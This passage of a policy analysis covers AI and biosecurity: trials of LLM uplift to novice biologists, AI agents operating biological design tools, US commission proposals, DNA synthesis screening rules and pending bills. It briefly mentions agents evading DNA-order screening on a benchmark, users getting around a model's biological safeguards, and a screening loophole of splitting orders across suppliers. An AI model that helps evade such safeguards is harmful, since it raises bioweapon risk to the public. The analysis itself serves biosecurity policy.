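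Novices can get much of this help themselves. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of hard problems to solve on a computer. Some used only the internet, while others could also use several LLMs from 2025. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

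The sample was small. Ten participants without a science background answered the written questions, each sometimes with LLMs and sometimes without, and 47 with a technical background did the coding tasks, usually one each. The comparison with experts also favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. But a fourfold difference is too large for these limitations to explain. The novices also didn't use the models well, since the LLMs often scored higher on their own than when a novice was using them.

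One of the two models in RAND's exercise had refused many detailed questions. In this study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the safeguards.

AI companies had started to take the risk more seriously by then. Anthropic ran its own trials with novices and found that Claude Opus 4 noticeably helped them plan how to acquire a biological weapon. This was one reason it released the model in 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used before. Zhang and colleagues point out that trials like these had only around eight to ten participants. The evidence was weak, but Anthropic had decided that it could no longer rule out the danger. The commission's staff had been fairly comfortable ruling it out sixteen months earlier.

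### Novices in a laboratory

None of this tests the staff's argument about skill, because it was all done at a desk. The best test so far took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

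Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants received training only in safety and, before random assignment, in how to use LLMs. They had to find their own instructions and choose their own materials. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

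| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

On the main outcome, the LLMs made no detectable difference. Almost everyone failed, with or without them.

The LLM group showed signs of a smaller benefit. It did better on four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members got that far. Its members also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They calculated this after seeing the main results, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison. A large benefit from these models looks unlikely, but a modest one looks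 more likely than none.

The trial was also much less sensitive than its designers intended. They had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the LLM group to finish the core tasks. Outside experts and professional forecasters had guessed 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

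As the weeks passed, participants with LLMs came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped a great deal. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. This fits the staff's argument, since handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading about it.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

A later analysis complicates that account. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the trial. The three researchers work with RAND and with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats. They concentrated on a task that began with a purely mental step, picking the right pieces of DNA from a list.

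In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the LLM group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. Many had asked for both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones, so the other 44 had not all failed at the lab work, as it had appeared. According to the notebooks, only 29 people made their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method. The 12 who succeeded were 41 percent of those 29, compared with 21 percent of the 56.

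A good part of the failure therefore came before any hands-on work, partly because the models often gave wrong advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

This weakens the trial as evidence that skill is the barrier, but it doesn't show how much good advice would help novices. The 29 who chose correctly were probably more capable or more careful than the rest, and might have done better in the lab for that reason, though most of them still failed.

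Others at SecureBio doubt that basic skill was ever much of an obstacle. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people find hard to write down, as a single category. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without, whole procedures take weeks to months, and diagnosing undocumented failures takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things.

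The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But only about one in fifteen completed the core tasks, even after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Someone working in secret would also lack the teachers that most of the students in Jia and colleagues' examples had.

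If people need to tell good advice from bad to benefit from an LLM, trained people should gain more than novices. Hong and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why AI seems to help professional researchers but did so little for their participants. The same reasoning applies to misuse. The staff saw no risk of concern in experts using LLMs, and the trials described here do not test that view because they all recruited novices. A biology graduate with some laboratory experience and no knowledge of pathogens may have more to gain than either a complete beginner or a virologist, but fits neither of the staff's two types of user.

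### Agents that run the design tools

The table cell for amateurs using biological design tools (BDTs) has become the least accurate. The Commission's staff foresaw that this could happen if a future chatbot helped amateurs program BDTs. They called such a chatbot "still far from a reality", although one company already had something similar for its own employees.

By June 2026 the general-purpose models could do some of this. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND tested seven LLMs as agents that could browse the web, run software and carry out a task in several steps. They first asked the models to name a suitable BDT for a given job. Many scored around 80 percent when the question was about what a tool does, but all of them did worse when it described a realistic project and left them to work out what kind of tool the project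 needed.

In the next test, the agents could operate two BDTs on simple exercises, but most could not do so reliably. They often failed because of mistakes in handling data or working without supervision. Giving an agent more biological detail did not consistently improve its work, so a user's expertise may matter less here than the staff assumed in their table.

These were toy exercises, and Lee and colleagues did not make any of the designs in a laboratory. They concluded that agents may help people without expertise use BDTs, and that someone should test more directly whether agents can design something dangerous. The staff described BDTs as "likely inaccessible" to amateurs, which is no longer a safe assumption.

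*ABC-Bench* is a set of computer tasks for AI agents, including writing code for laboratory robots and evading the screening of DNA orders. Every agent tested did better than the median human expert. The staff had treated evading screening as something only an expert with a BDT might manage.

In RAND's tests, safeguards often caused the leading models that run only on their developers' servers to refuse questions about risky subjects and requests to work with viral proteins. These safeguards protect against misuse of those models, but they are less effective for models whose weights anyone can download, because developers can't monitor or block what users do with them.

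### Where the commission left the question

The commission's final report came out in April 2025, a month after the National Academies' review and before the laboratory trial had begun. By then the commission had moved from rating the danger to proposing how Congress should address it, though its staff had described the risk as mostly in the future. This change was sensible because safeguards take years to set up and the staff's reassurance applied only to the models available at the time.

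Later tests have improved faster than the commission's published reasoning. By August 2026, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had found that many tasks in the standard tests were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers think are most relevant to real danger. Developers have also begun to test ordinary laboratory work. For *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI put together 100 tasks in reading the messy raw experimental data that scientists deal with every day. A model that can explain why an experiment failed would replace some of a mentor's help.

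### What would settle the disagreement

People who think the 2024 judgment is out of date have a good argument. The staff relied on the claims that LLMs add no useful information, that amateurs cannot use BDTs, and that making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill. The first is now false and the second is doubtful. The evidence for the third comes mainly from a trial of models that are more than a year old and gave bad advice that newer models avoid. Lack of knowledge has also been an obstacle in the past. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to use botulinum toxin, and Mouton and colleagues blame the cult's poor understanding of the bacterium that makes it, which is the sort of gap a good LLM might fill.

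Those who think laboratory skill is still the main barrier can reply that people have used test scores to predict large uplift for years, and that when someone measured it in a laboratory, it was small or absent. The trial was also easier than a real attack. Participants had a working laboratory and materials, and did the tasks separately rather than as one project. A real attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention, then produce a dangerous agent in quantity and spread it. The National Academies committee thought that the basic problems of producing and delivering a biological weapon had not changed in recent years.

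At the end of 2026, the second group is probably still right about complete beginners, but by a much smaller margin than in 2024. Nobody should be confident that it is right until there are results for current models.

The most useful evidence would come from repeating the trial with those models, again with a harmless virus and the safety filters off, but with some participants using agents. If 30 percent of the LLM group and 6 percent of the internet group finished the core tasks, the 2024 judgment would be wrong, and a trial of the same size would almost certainly detect the difference. Detecting a doubling from 6 to 12 percent would take roughly 350 people in each group, by a standard calculation.

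A second null result would be harder to interpret, and its meaning would depend heavily on the transcripts. If the models gave correct advice throughout and the novices still failed in the lab, that would be strong evidence for the skill barrier. If the advice was wrong again, the result would be weak evidence about the next generation of models.

Even if AI makes novices much more likely to succeed in the laboratory, the overall danger might grow by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a repeat of the trial in which LLMs made novices five times as likely to succeed, and associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That seems plausible, because such outbreaks can also come from accidents and from trained scientists, and because laboratory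 success is only one part of an attack. A doubling would still be very serious if the outbreak were a pandemic.

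## Who should check AI models and DNA orders

If AI can help someone design a dangerous virus or toxin, two obvious safeguards are to test AI models before their public release and to have companies that make DNA check each order before shipping it. The commission's staff discussed both in 2024. By December 2026 the federal government had written enforceable rules for the DNA that federally funded laboratories buy, but no comparable rules for AI models.

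### The staff's options for AI models

The fourth white paper, NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio*, is dated January 31, 2024. The paper, written by staff, describes its options as ideas the commission was considering as it worked toward official recommendations, so it is fair to compare them with the final report. Almost every option is worded as something Congress or an agency "could" do. Three options deal with oversight and future risk.

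| Option | Who would act | What they would look at | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on publishing harmful code | Agencies such as DoD and the National Institutes of Health, with AI developers and scientific journals | Computer code for models that someone could use for harm, and safeguards on public models | Advice only |
| Independent risk-assessment group | Outside experts, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would consult the intelligence agencies | AI models and the particular biological risks they pose | Assessment, with no stated power to demand access or block a release |
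| Yearly intelligence assessment | Intelligence agencies, with academic and industry experts | Emerging threats and possible countermeasures | Information that could justify new oversight |

None of these would have let anyone stop a release. The publication guidance would have been voluntary for journals and developers, and developers can share code without a journal. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops technical standards and measurement methods and is not mainly a regulator. The staff did not say whether developers would have to submit their models to the new group, or what would happen to a model that did badly.

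They were clearer that they wanted to avoid a slow process that "might stifle innovation". The group would need people who understood both biology and computer science, and it would have to work quickly and adapt its methods to each type of model.

The intelligence assessment would be unclassified, perhaps with a classified annex. It would bring together what different agencies knew and push them to hire people trained in both AI and biology. The staff paired it with a study comparing American AIxBio with adversaries' work, so that the government could set its oversight without giving up a competitive advantage. How strict the safety rules were would then depend partly on how close China was to the United States in AIxBio.

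### The reply of April 2024

Four organizations sent the commission a joint reply on April 9, 2024: the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the biological program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs at Texas A&M University. In the reply, *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) supported almost every option in the white paper. They "strongly" agreed with the independent risk assessments and the publication guidance. They supported just as strongly a proposed consortium in which government, companies and universities would share knowledge, because the Johns Hopkins center had concluded from a November 2023 meeting with leading AI laboratories that people needed somewhere to discuss safety test results.

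The four organizations complained that most of the options came too late in the process or were not mandatory. By the time scientists submit a paper, they have already shared any dangerous information with their collaborators, often without much security. Journals also don't want to act as censors, and have often asked the government to make these decisions earlier. The organizations wanted officials to review potentially harmful algorithms before anyone funded or started the work, as others had recommended for risky research on pathogens. That would suit a university project with a federal grant, but it would suit a commercial chatbot much less well, because the government doesn't fund the chatbot and the developer often can't tell what it will be able to do until after training.

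Hopkins and colleagues also wanted the commission to spell out the risk group's duties before anyone chose its members. The group would decide which risks mattered most and which models to cover. It would also need ways to keep dangerous models from becoming fully open-source and to stop people from turning dangerous designs into physical material. The group would review most tools quickly, but look much harder at any that made it faster, cheaper or easier to build a pandemic pathogen from scratch or to give a pathogen new pandemic properties.

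They supported the yearly intelligence assessment but noted that it would not reduce risk by itself. They accepted the comparison with other countries as one input to policy but not as the main basis for deciding how strict oversight should be.

Above all, they asked the commission to concentrate on two dangers:

- AI that makes it easier to bring back viruses with pandemic potential that are extinct or survive only in laboratories and other collections
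- AI that makes it easier to create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic

They argued that this narrow focus would leave the vast majority of AI work in biology alone.

Hopkins and colleagues made two main requests, both of which went well beyond the white paper. The first was that developers of models with significant potential for misuse should have to evaluate them, partly through "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results. A government agency would audit the models and tell Congress what further powers it needed to deal with a dangerous one. Hopkins and colleagues said it was unclear whether any agency had the authority to audit a model, or to act if it found a problem. The second request was that Congress make every gene synthesis company screen all its customers and orders, and make every buyer use a company that did so.

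Their smaller requests included more training in red teaming and limits on access to the riskiest biological design tools (BDTs), whose academic developers usually share them freely. They supported more shared laboratories, data and computing, provided these came with security rules.

The narrow focus is the most persuasive part of the reply, because a regulator could ignore nearly everything else. But it requires a test for whether a model has become dangerous in one of these two ways, and nobody had a good one in April 2024. Many of the tests researchers have built since then are no longer informative. A law passed in 2024 would have had to let an agency choose the tests and keep replacing them.

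### How companies screen DNA orders

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed how someone could misuse the technology. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software that companies could use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

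For NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a two-page paper from April of that year, the commission's staff drew a diagram of how screening works when a company does it:

1. A researcher designs a sequence and orders it.
2. The company, or a contractor, compares the sequence with a database that includes parts of known pathogens and toxins.
3. The company or contractor checks who the customer is.
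4. The company decides whether to make the DNA. If it refuses, it may alert the authorities.

In 2023, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published guidance suggesting that companies turn down worrying DNA orders and report them to the FBI, but no law required them to do either. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, had its own protocol from 2017, which was also voluntary and differed from the government's. Some orders went through no screening at all, and officials knew little about what companies did in practice.

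Even a careful company faces hard decisions about which DNA orders should raise concern. Experts agree on some sequences that code for certain pathogens, but on little else. A short piece of a dangerous virus may be harmless and useful for research, so the right level of concern can depend on which part of the genome someone orders and how much of it.

The staff acknowledged that screening would mostly catch accidental orders and unsophisticated attackers, since a capable state or group could make its own DNA. Complete beginners usually fail in the laboratory even without screening. However, AI may add attackers who have a workable plan and some laboratory skill but no way to make DNA themselves. Screening is a much better defense against them than against a government weapons program.

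The staff also worried that AI could design harmful sequences that did not resemble anything in the databases, though they thought this was probably beyond the technology of the time. Within a year, the National Academies committee thought that existing tools might already be able to do this with known toxins. The staff proposed collecting better data on what sequences do, so that software could judge a sequence by its function as well as its resemblance to known threats.

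Small benchtop machines, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, posed another problem. The staff cited projections that within two to five years these machines would be able to make sequences as long as the genomes of the smallest viruses.

Later that month the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) made screening a condition of federal research money. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) gave funding agencies 180 days to start requiring grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies that followed the framework's practices. Companies could still mostly vouch for their own compliance, and the condition did not apply to buyers without federal money.

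### What recommendation 4.4a directs

The commission's formal position is in section 4.4 of its final report, *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*. The section mainly criticizes the government. Officials rely on temporary bans, which make researchers lose time and public trust, and on lists of dangerous organisms, which work badly for risks that nobody understands yet. Several agencies inspect the same laboratories and ask the same questions. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on gene synthesis, and many of the agencies responsible for biosecurity treat it as a secondary task.

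In recommendation 4.4a, the commission calls on Congress to make federal agencies promote safer and more responsible work in biotechnology. This is so broad that almost any agency could claim to be doing it already. As "one solution," the commission more specifically proposes a new government entity with five jobs, preferably in the Department of Commerce.

- **Finding risks.** It would test equipment and tools, and set up a no-fault reporting system and a channel for whistleblowers.
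- **Funding research.** It would pay for new safety and security tools.
- **Spreading good practice.** It would standardize practices across funding agencies and help train people.
- **Making and enforcing policy.** It would immediately take over the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain dangerous organisms and toxins, and enforce gene synthesis screening. It would also license laboratories at the two highest levels of biological containment.
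- **Working abroad.** It would develop standards and share technical advances with other countries.

This entity would be much more powerful than the risk group in the white paper, but the commission says little about AI in describing it. The commission mentions AI-powered protein design as a reason to update old policies, and machine learning as a way to judge unfamiliar sequences. It wants the entity to help other agencies with cybersecurity policies that involve biological algorithms and data. The "advanced tools" that the entity would test could but need not include AI models. The commission cites the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up within NIST a year after ChatGPT came out, as an example of a slow reaction, but gives it no role.

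The commission is firmer about screening DNA orders. It complains that the standards were still voluntary in February 2025 and describes the industry as "united" in wanting an enforceable approach. But it never says whether the new entity would enforce screening for every company and customer or only where federal money is involved, which was the main point in dispute.

| Proposal from 2024 | Who made it | What became of it in 4.4a |
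|---|---|---|
| Guidance on publishing harmful code | Commission staff | Left out |
| Independent group to assess AI models | Commission staff | Weakened for AI: a broader and stronger body, with no explicit duty to assess models |
| Yearly intelligence assessment of AIxBio | Commission staff | Left out, though the entity would look for new risks continually |
| Mandatory testing of AI models | Hopkins and colleagues | Left out |
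| Mandatory screening of all DNA orders | Hopkins and colleagues | Partly taken up: enforcement, but for an unspecified group |

The commission doesn't explain why it dropped the AI options. It notes that lawmakers were "still grappling" with how to legislate on AI safety, so it may have preferred to leave that issue to others. But it is odd that the commission predicted in the same report that AI would soon transform all of biology, yet proposed a plan for preventing harm that would work almost as well if AI did not exist.

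The Scowcroft Institute, one of the four organizations, influenced the new entity more than the treatment of AI. The commission supports its proposal by citing the institute's January 2025 paper, which describes a possible independent authority for responsible biology. The commission's version would be less independent. It chose Commerce partly because the department has a "culture of promoting innovation", which is a questionable qualification for an enforcer. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. But Commerce already contains NIST, which has much of the technical skill the job requires.

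### Federal rules since May 2025

President Trump signed executive order 14292 on biological research on May 5, 2025, less than a month after the final report came out. It called for revising or replacing the 2024 policy on risky pathogen research and the 2024 screening framework. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, adds that the order called for enforcement terms and a strategy to extend screening to buyers who don't receive federal money. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also presented screening as an important safeguard.

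The new research policy came out in July 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), it applies when scientists plan to make or modify an organism that meets the definition of "dangerous gain of function", even if the plan came from computer work. Gain of function means giving an organism new or stronger abilities. The policy therefore covers a team that uses an AI model to design such a virus and intends to build it. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing the model, unless that work involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern.

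This makes sense only if the physical organism is the only danger. A published model can also give the ability to design one to people whom no American funding rule will reach, which is why Hopkins and colleagues had wanted a review before the work began. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes a more basic worry among scientists, even some who supported tighter regulation, that the vague wording would make it harder to know which studies the government would support.

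The replacement for the screening framework took until November 5, 2026, 15 months past the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it will work. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. These suppliers must:

- put every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA) through screening software or a service that NIST has verified
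- verify their customers
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy fills several of the gaps that the commission's staff found in 2024. NIST will maintain one list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them, and will test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their checks. Reporting will be mandatory. Benchtop machines will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

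A violator can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

None of this binds buyers yet. The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, ending in October 2027. NIST first has to write its standards and verify the screeners. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, says HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture. The FBI will receive reports and the funding agencies will impose penalties, so the work will still be spread over about as many agencies as the commission complained about.

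The Congressional Research Service points out that the policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the people who make AI models and design tools. It also notes that Congress has not passed a law giving the government broad authority to regulate AI.

### Gaps in the screening policy and the bills to fill them

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, relays the views of three American specialists, who all see some value in the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work in so little time. NTI shares this worry because NIST's duties depend on available funding.

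Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is more concerned about the 50-nucleotide threshold, because an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy doesn't apply outside the United States, and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence. The policy also covers only new benchtop machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use, but doesn't require them to.

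The largest gap is that private companies and individuals who take no federal money can still buy DNA from suppliers that don't screen orders. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening.

Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had already introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules on gene synthesis security. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) trace the bill partly to the commission's call for an overhaul of biosafety and biosecurity oversight. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the bill, and the Office of Senator Tom Cotton lists the commission among its endorsers. By endorsing the bill, the commission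 took the clear position on mandatory screening that it had avoided in its final report.

In June 2026, a group that included researchers, AI companies, some gene synthesis companies and former White House officials sent Congress an open letter, published as GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills into one law that covers every supplier selling to American or foreign customers, with rules from Commerce within a year and a review every two years. NTI hopes the law will pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The current bills lapse when this Congress ends, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

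There are many bills on AI and biology, but their aims are more modest. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has an appendix of about fifteen pages listing legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. One Senate bill, S. 3952, would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes provisions against the unintended use of AI for biological and other weapons. Another, S. 4363, would add engineered biology to the next federal assessment of biological threats, which would revive a small part of the staff's idea for a yearly intelligence report.

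### Should DNA screening be mandatory?

Opponents of a mandate can point out that voluntary screening has worked fairly well. Members of the industry consortium account for most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, and they screen even though no law requires it. A company can change its software in a week, while the government took 13 years to revise a guidance document. A national mandate might also send customers abroad, as the commission's staff warned in 2024.

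Another worry is regulatory capture, in which established companies support rules that keep out new competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counts this among the main challenges for screening policy. Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which both endorsed the Senate bill, are among the four companies that control much of the bulk market. Ginkgo Bioworks, the company of the commission's first chair, also endorsed the bill.

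Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) make a good case in *Competitive Compliance* that regulatory capture is unlikely here. Free screening software is available, so a new company would not need to build its own. The big companies' advantage in the bulk market comes from manufacturing at scale, and small companies mostly compete on sequences that are hard to make, where screening is a small part of the cost. Companies and scientists told Hovde and colleagues that their biggest expense was uncertainty about what counted as good enough, which a clear rule would reduce. Two of the three work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for mandatory screening, so the three may not have heard every objection in their interviews.

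They also cite a British study that estimated £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. Such an estimate depends on guesses about how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent one. But the policy would still break even if the benefits were only about 29% of what the study estimated.

Experts estimate that about 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened. An attacker who expects one company to refuse an order can look for another that won't, so screening 80 percent of orders provides less than 80 percent of the protection of screening them all. Voluntary screening also puts the companies that do it at a disadvantage, since they pay for checks that their competitors skip.

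The law is less likely to drive business abroad if it covers everyone who sells to American customers. Foreign companies would then have to screen or give up the American market, and Hopkins thinks this incentive may spread screening to other countries without a diplomatic agreement. A mandate would still miss attackers who buy and work overseas.

The remaining choice is between executive policy and law. A president can change the November policy at any time, and the 2024 framework lasted only about a year before the next president ordered agencies to revise or replace it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned of such "whiplash" and suggested that Congress make screening permanent while letting agencies update the technical details. That division seems right because a list of dangerous sequences written into a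 statute would soon be out of date.

### Should tests of AI models be mandatory?

The case for voluntary checks is stronger for AI models than for DNA orders, because there is less agreement about what to test. Screening a DNA order means answering a definite question, even if some answers are uncertain, whereas people testing a chatbot have to predict what many different users might do with it. Good results may mean that the model is safe, that the testers didn't try hard enough, or that the test was too easy.

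Companies can also act on weak evidence. Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 after small trials that could not settle whether the model was dangerous. A regulator might have struggled to justify ordering the same protections. Since then OpenAI has published a framework that covers biological risks, and offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Compulsory tests could make matters worse if developers trained their models to pass the tests and stopped looking for other problems.

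But a company that sets its own limits can loosen them when a competitor gets ahead, and a less careful company doesn't have to set any. Users can also get around existing safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its biological protections. Anthropic did not say that they meant any harm, but someone who does mean harm might use the same methods.

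Downloadable models make the problem harder because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so any useful check has to come before release. Many BDTs are downloadable, and their developers are often small academic groups that could not afford a long evaluation. The tiered system that Hopkins and colleagues proposed would help, because nearly all tools would get a quick review and only the few that bear directly on pandemics would get a thorough one.

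Anthropic itself now supports some mandatory rules. In June 2026 it proposed that governments require developers of the most advanced models to test them for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. This is close to what the four organizations asked the commission for in 2024. Anthropic's support makes it harder to argue that such rules would be unworkable, but it doesn't prove that they are good, because a leading developer has something to gain from rules that it already follows and its rivals may not.

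Congress could reasonably start by requiring the tests and giving an agency access to the results. It is harder to decide whether the agency should also be able to block a release. An agency with that power now would sometimes have to stop a useful model because of a test that few experts trusted. But if Congress waits for better tests before granting the power, the agency may learn that a downloadable model is dangerous and have no legal way to keep it off the internet.

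## Biological data, automated laboratories and computing

The commission treats data as the main limit on AI in biology. A model can learn only the patterns in its training data, and the commission thinks American biological data are too scattered and inconsistent to train the best models. It wants the government to connect the data it has already paid for, set a standard for new data and fund laboratories that can produce more.

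NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023) describes how data from two programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for DoD, went to waste. The programs, Technologies for Host Resilience and Prometheus, collected several kinds of molecular data from several species. DARPA ended both without giving the data to an organization that could afford to keep them. DoD's stated position was that data from a finished DARPA program should not go into an open or government-sponsored repository, so the same thing could happen to any other DARPA program.

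More often the data survive but are hard to combine. The commission criticizes even the best federal collections in section 4.1 of its final report, published online as *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*. The National Center for Biotechnology Information, part of the National Institutes of Health, has some of the most comprehensive genomic data in the world but keeps them in separate databases that weren't designed to work together. The Joint Genome Institute in California runs an exemplary program on microbes, but it covers only a small part of the field. A researcher who needs data from several such places might spend months on one question. American natural history collections also hold an estimated 800 million to 1 billion specimens, most of which researchers have never used.

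The White House had come to a similar view. Bergeson and Hutton (2023), in *OSTP Publishes Report on Vision, Needs, and Proposed Actions*, describe a federal plan to give biotechnology developers easier access to good data. It came out in December 2023, the same month as the interim report.

### Whether more data makes better models

The best direct evidence comes from models whose developers deliberately left data out. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, review three results:

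- The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, removed viral proteins from its training data. The model became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses.
- The developers of Evo 2, a model of whole genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model then did badly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people.
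- Some of Bloomfield's co-authors gave Evo 2 extra training on viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting other human viruses that it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

These experiments show that a model needs data on what it is supposed to predict, but not that ten times as much of the same data would make it much better. In the appendices to its final report, which begin with NSCEB's *Technical Glossary* (2025), the commission more confidently predicts, without giving a source, that language models trained on biological data "will improve exponentially over time".

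If other fields of biology have the same shortage of measurements that the National Academies committee found for viruses, experiments that measure what a sequence does will help more than another large batch of sequences. The commission's proposals would supply both kinds of data, but in very different amounts.

### The Web of Biological Data

In Recommendation 4.1a, the commission proposes a Web of Biological Data (WOBD). The Department of Energy (DOE) would choose one of its 17 National Laboratories to manage the system. In the first two years, the laboratory would work with existing datasets, test the system with NIST, and develop ways for different databases to exchange data. DOE would report its progress to Congress.

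After that, the WOBD would start connecting to all biological data from federally funded sources. It would host some data itself and link to the rest, so NCBI could keep its databases while researchers searched them through the new system. It would also offer analysis tools, and a research arm would work on making the system easy to use.

The commission wants security that matches the sensitivity of the data. It would leave most decisions to be made case by case, but NSCEB sets out some starting points:

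| Data | Usual access | Reason for tighter control |
|---|---|---|
| Plants, animals, microbes and fungi | Mostly open | Trade secrets, such as manufacturing conditions or farm yields |
| Human health | Controlled, under existing privacy laws | Already controlled |
| Other human data, such as location | Could be more open | Someone could use them to identify a person |
| What a biological system does, as opposed to what it is made of | Similar to other data | They give key insights into biology |

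In June 2026 Senators Young and Padilla, both commissioners, and Senators Mike Rounds and Andy Kim introduced a bill to create the system. Representatives Matt Van Epps and Jake Auchincloss introduced the House version, H.R. 9307, on the same day. The U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) would give DOE 180 days to choose a laboratory through a competition. The laboratory would test a first version on a few types of data within two years. Within five years, it would have to open the system to American researchers and connect it to every database that hosts federally funded data. The bill would authorize $500 million over those five years.

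In April 2025, the commission said the country had three years to act, but under this bill many researchers might wait until 2031 or later to use the commission's main data project.

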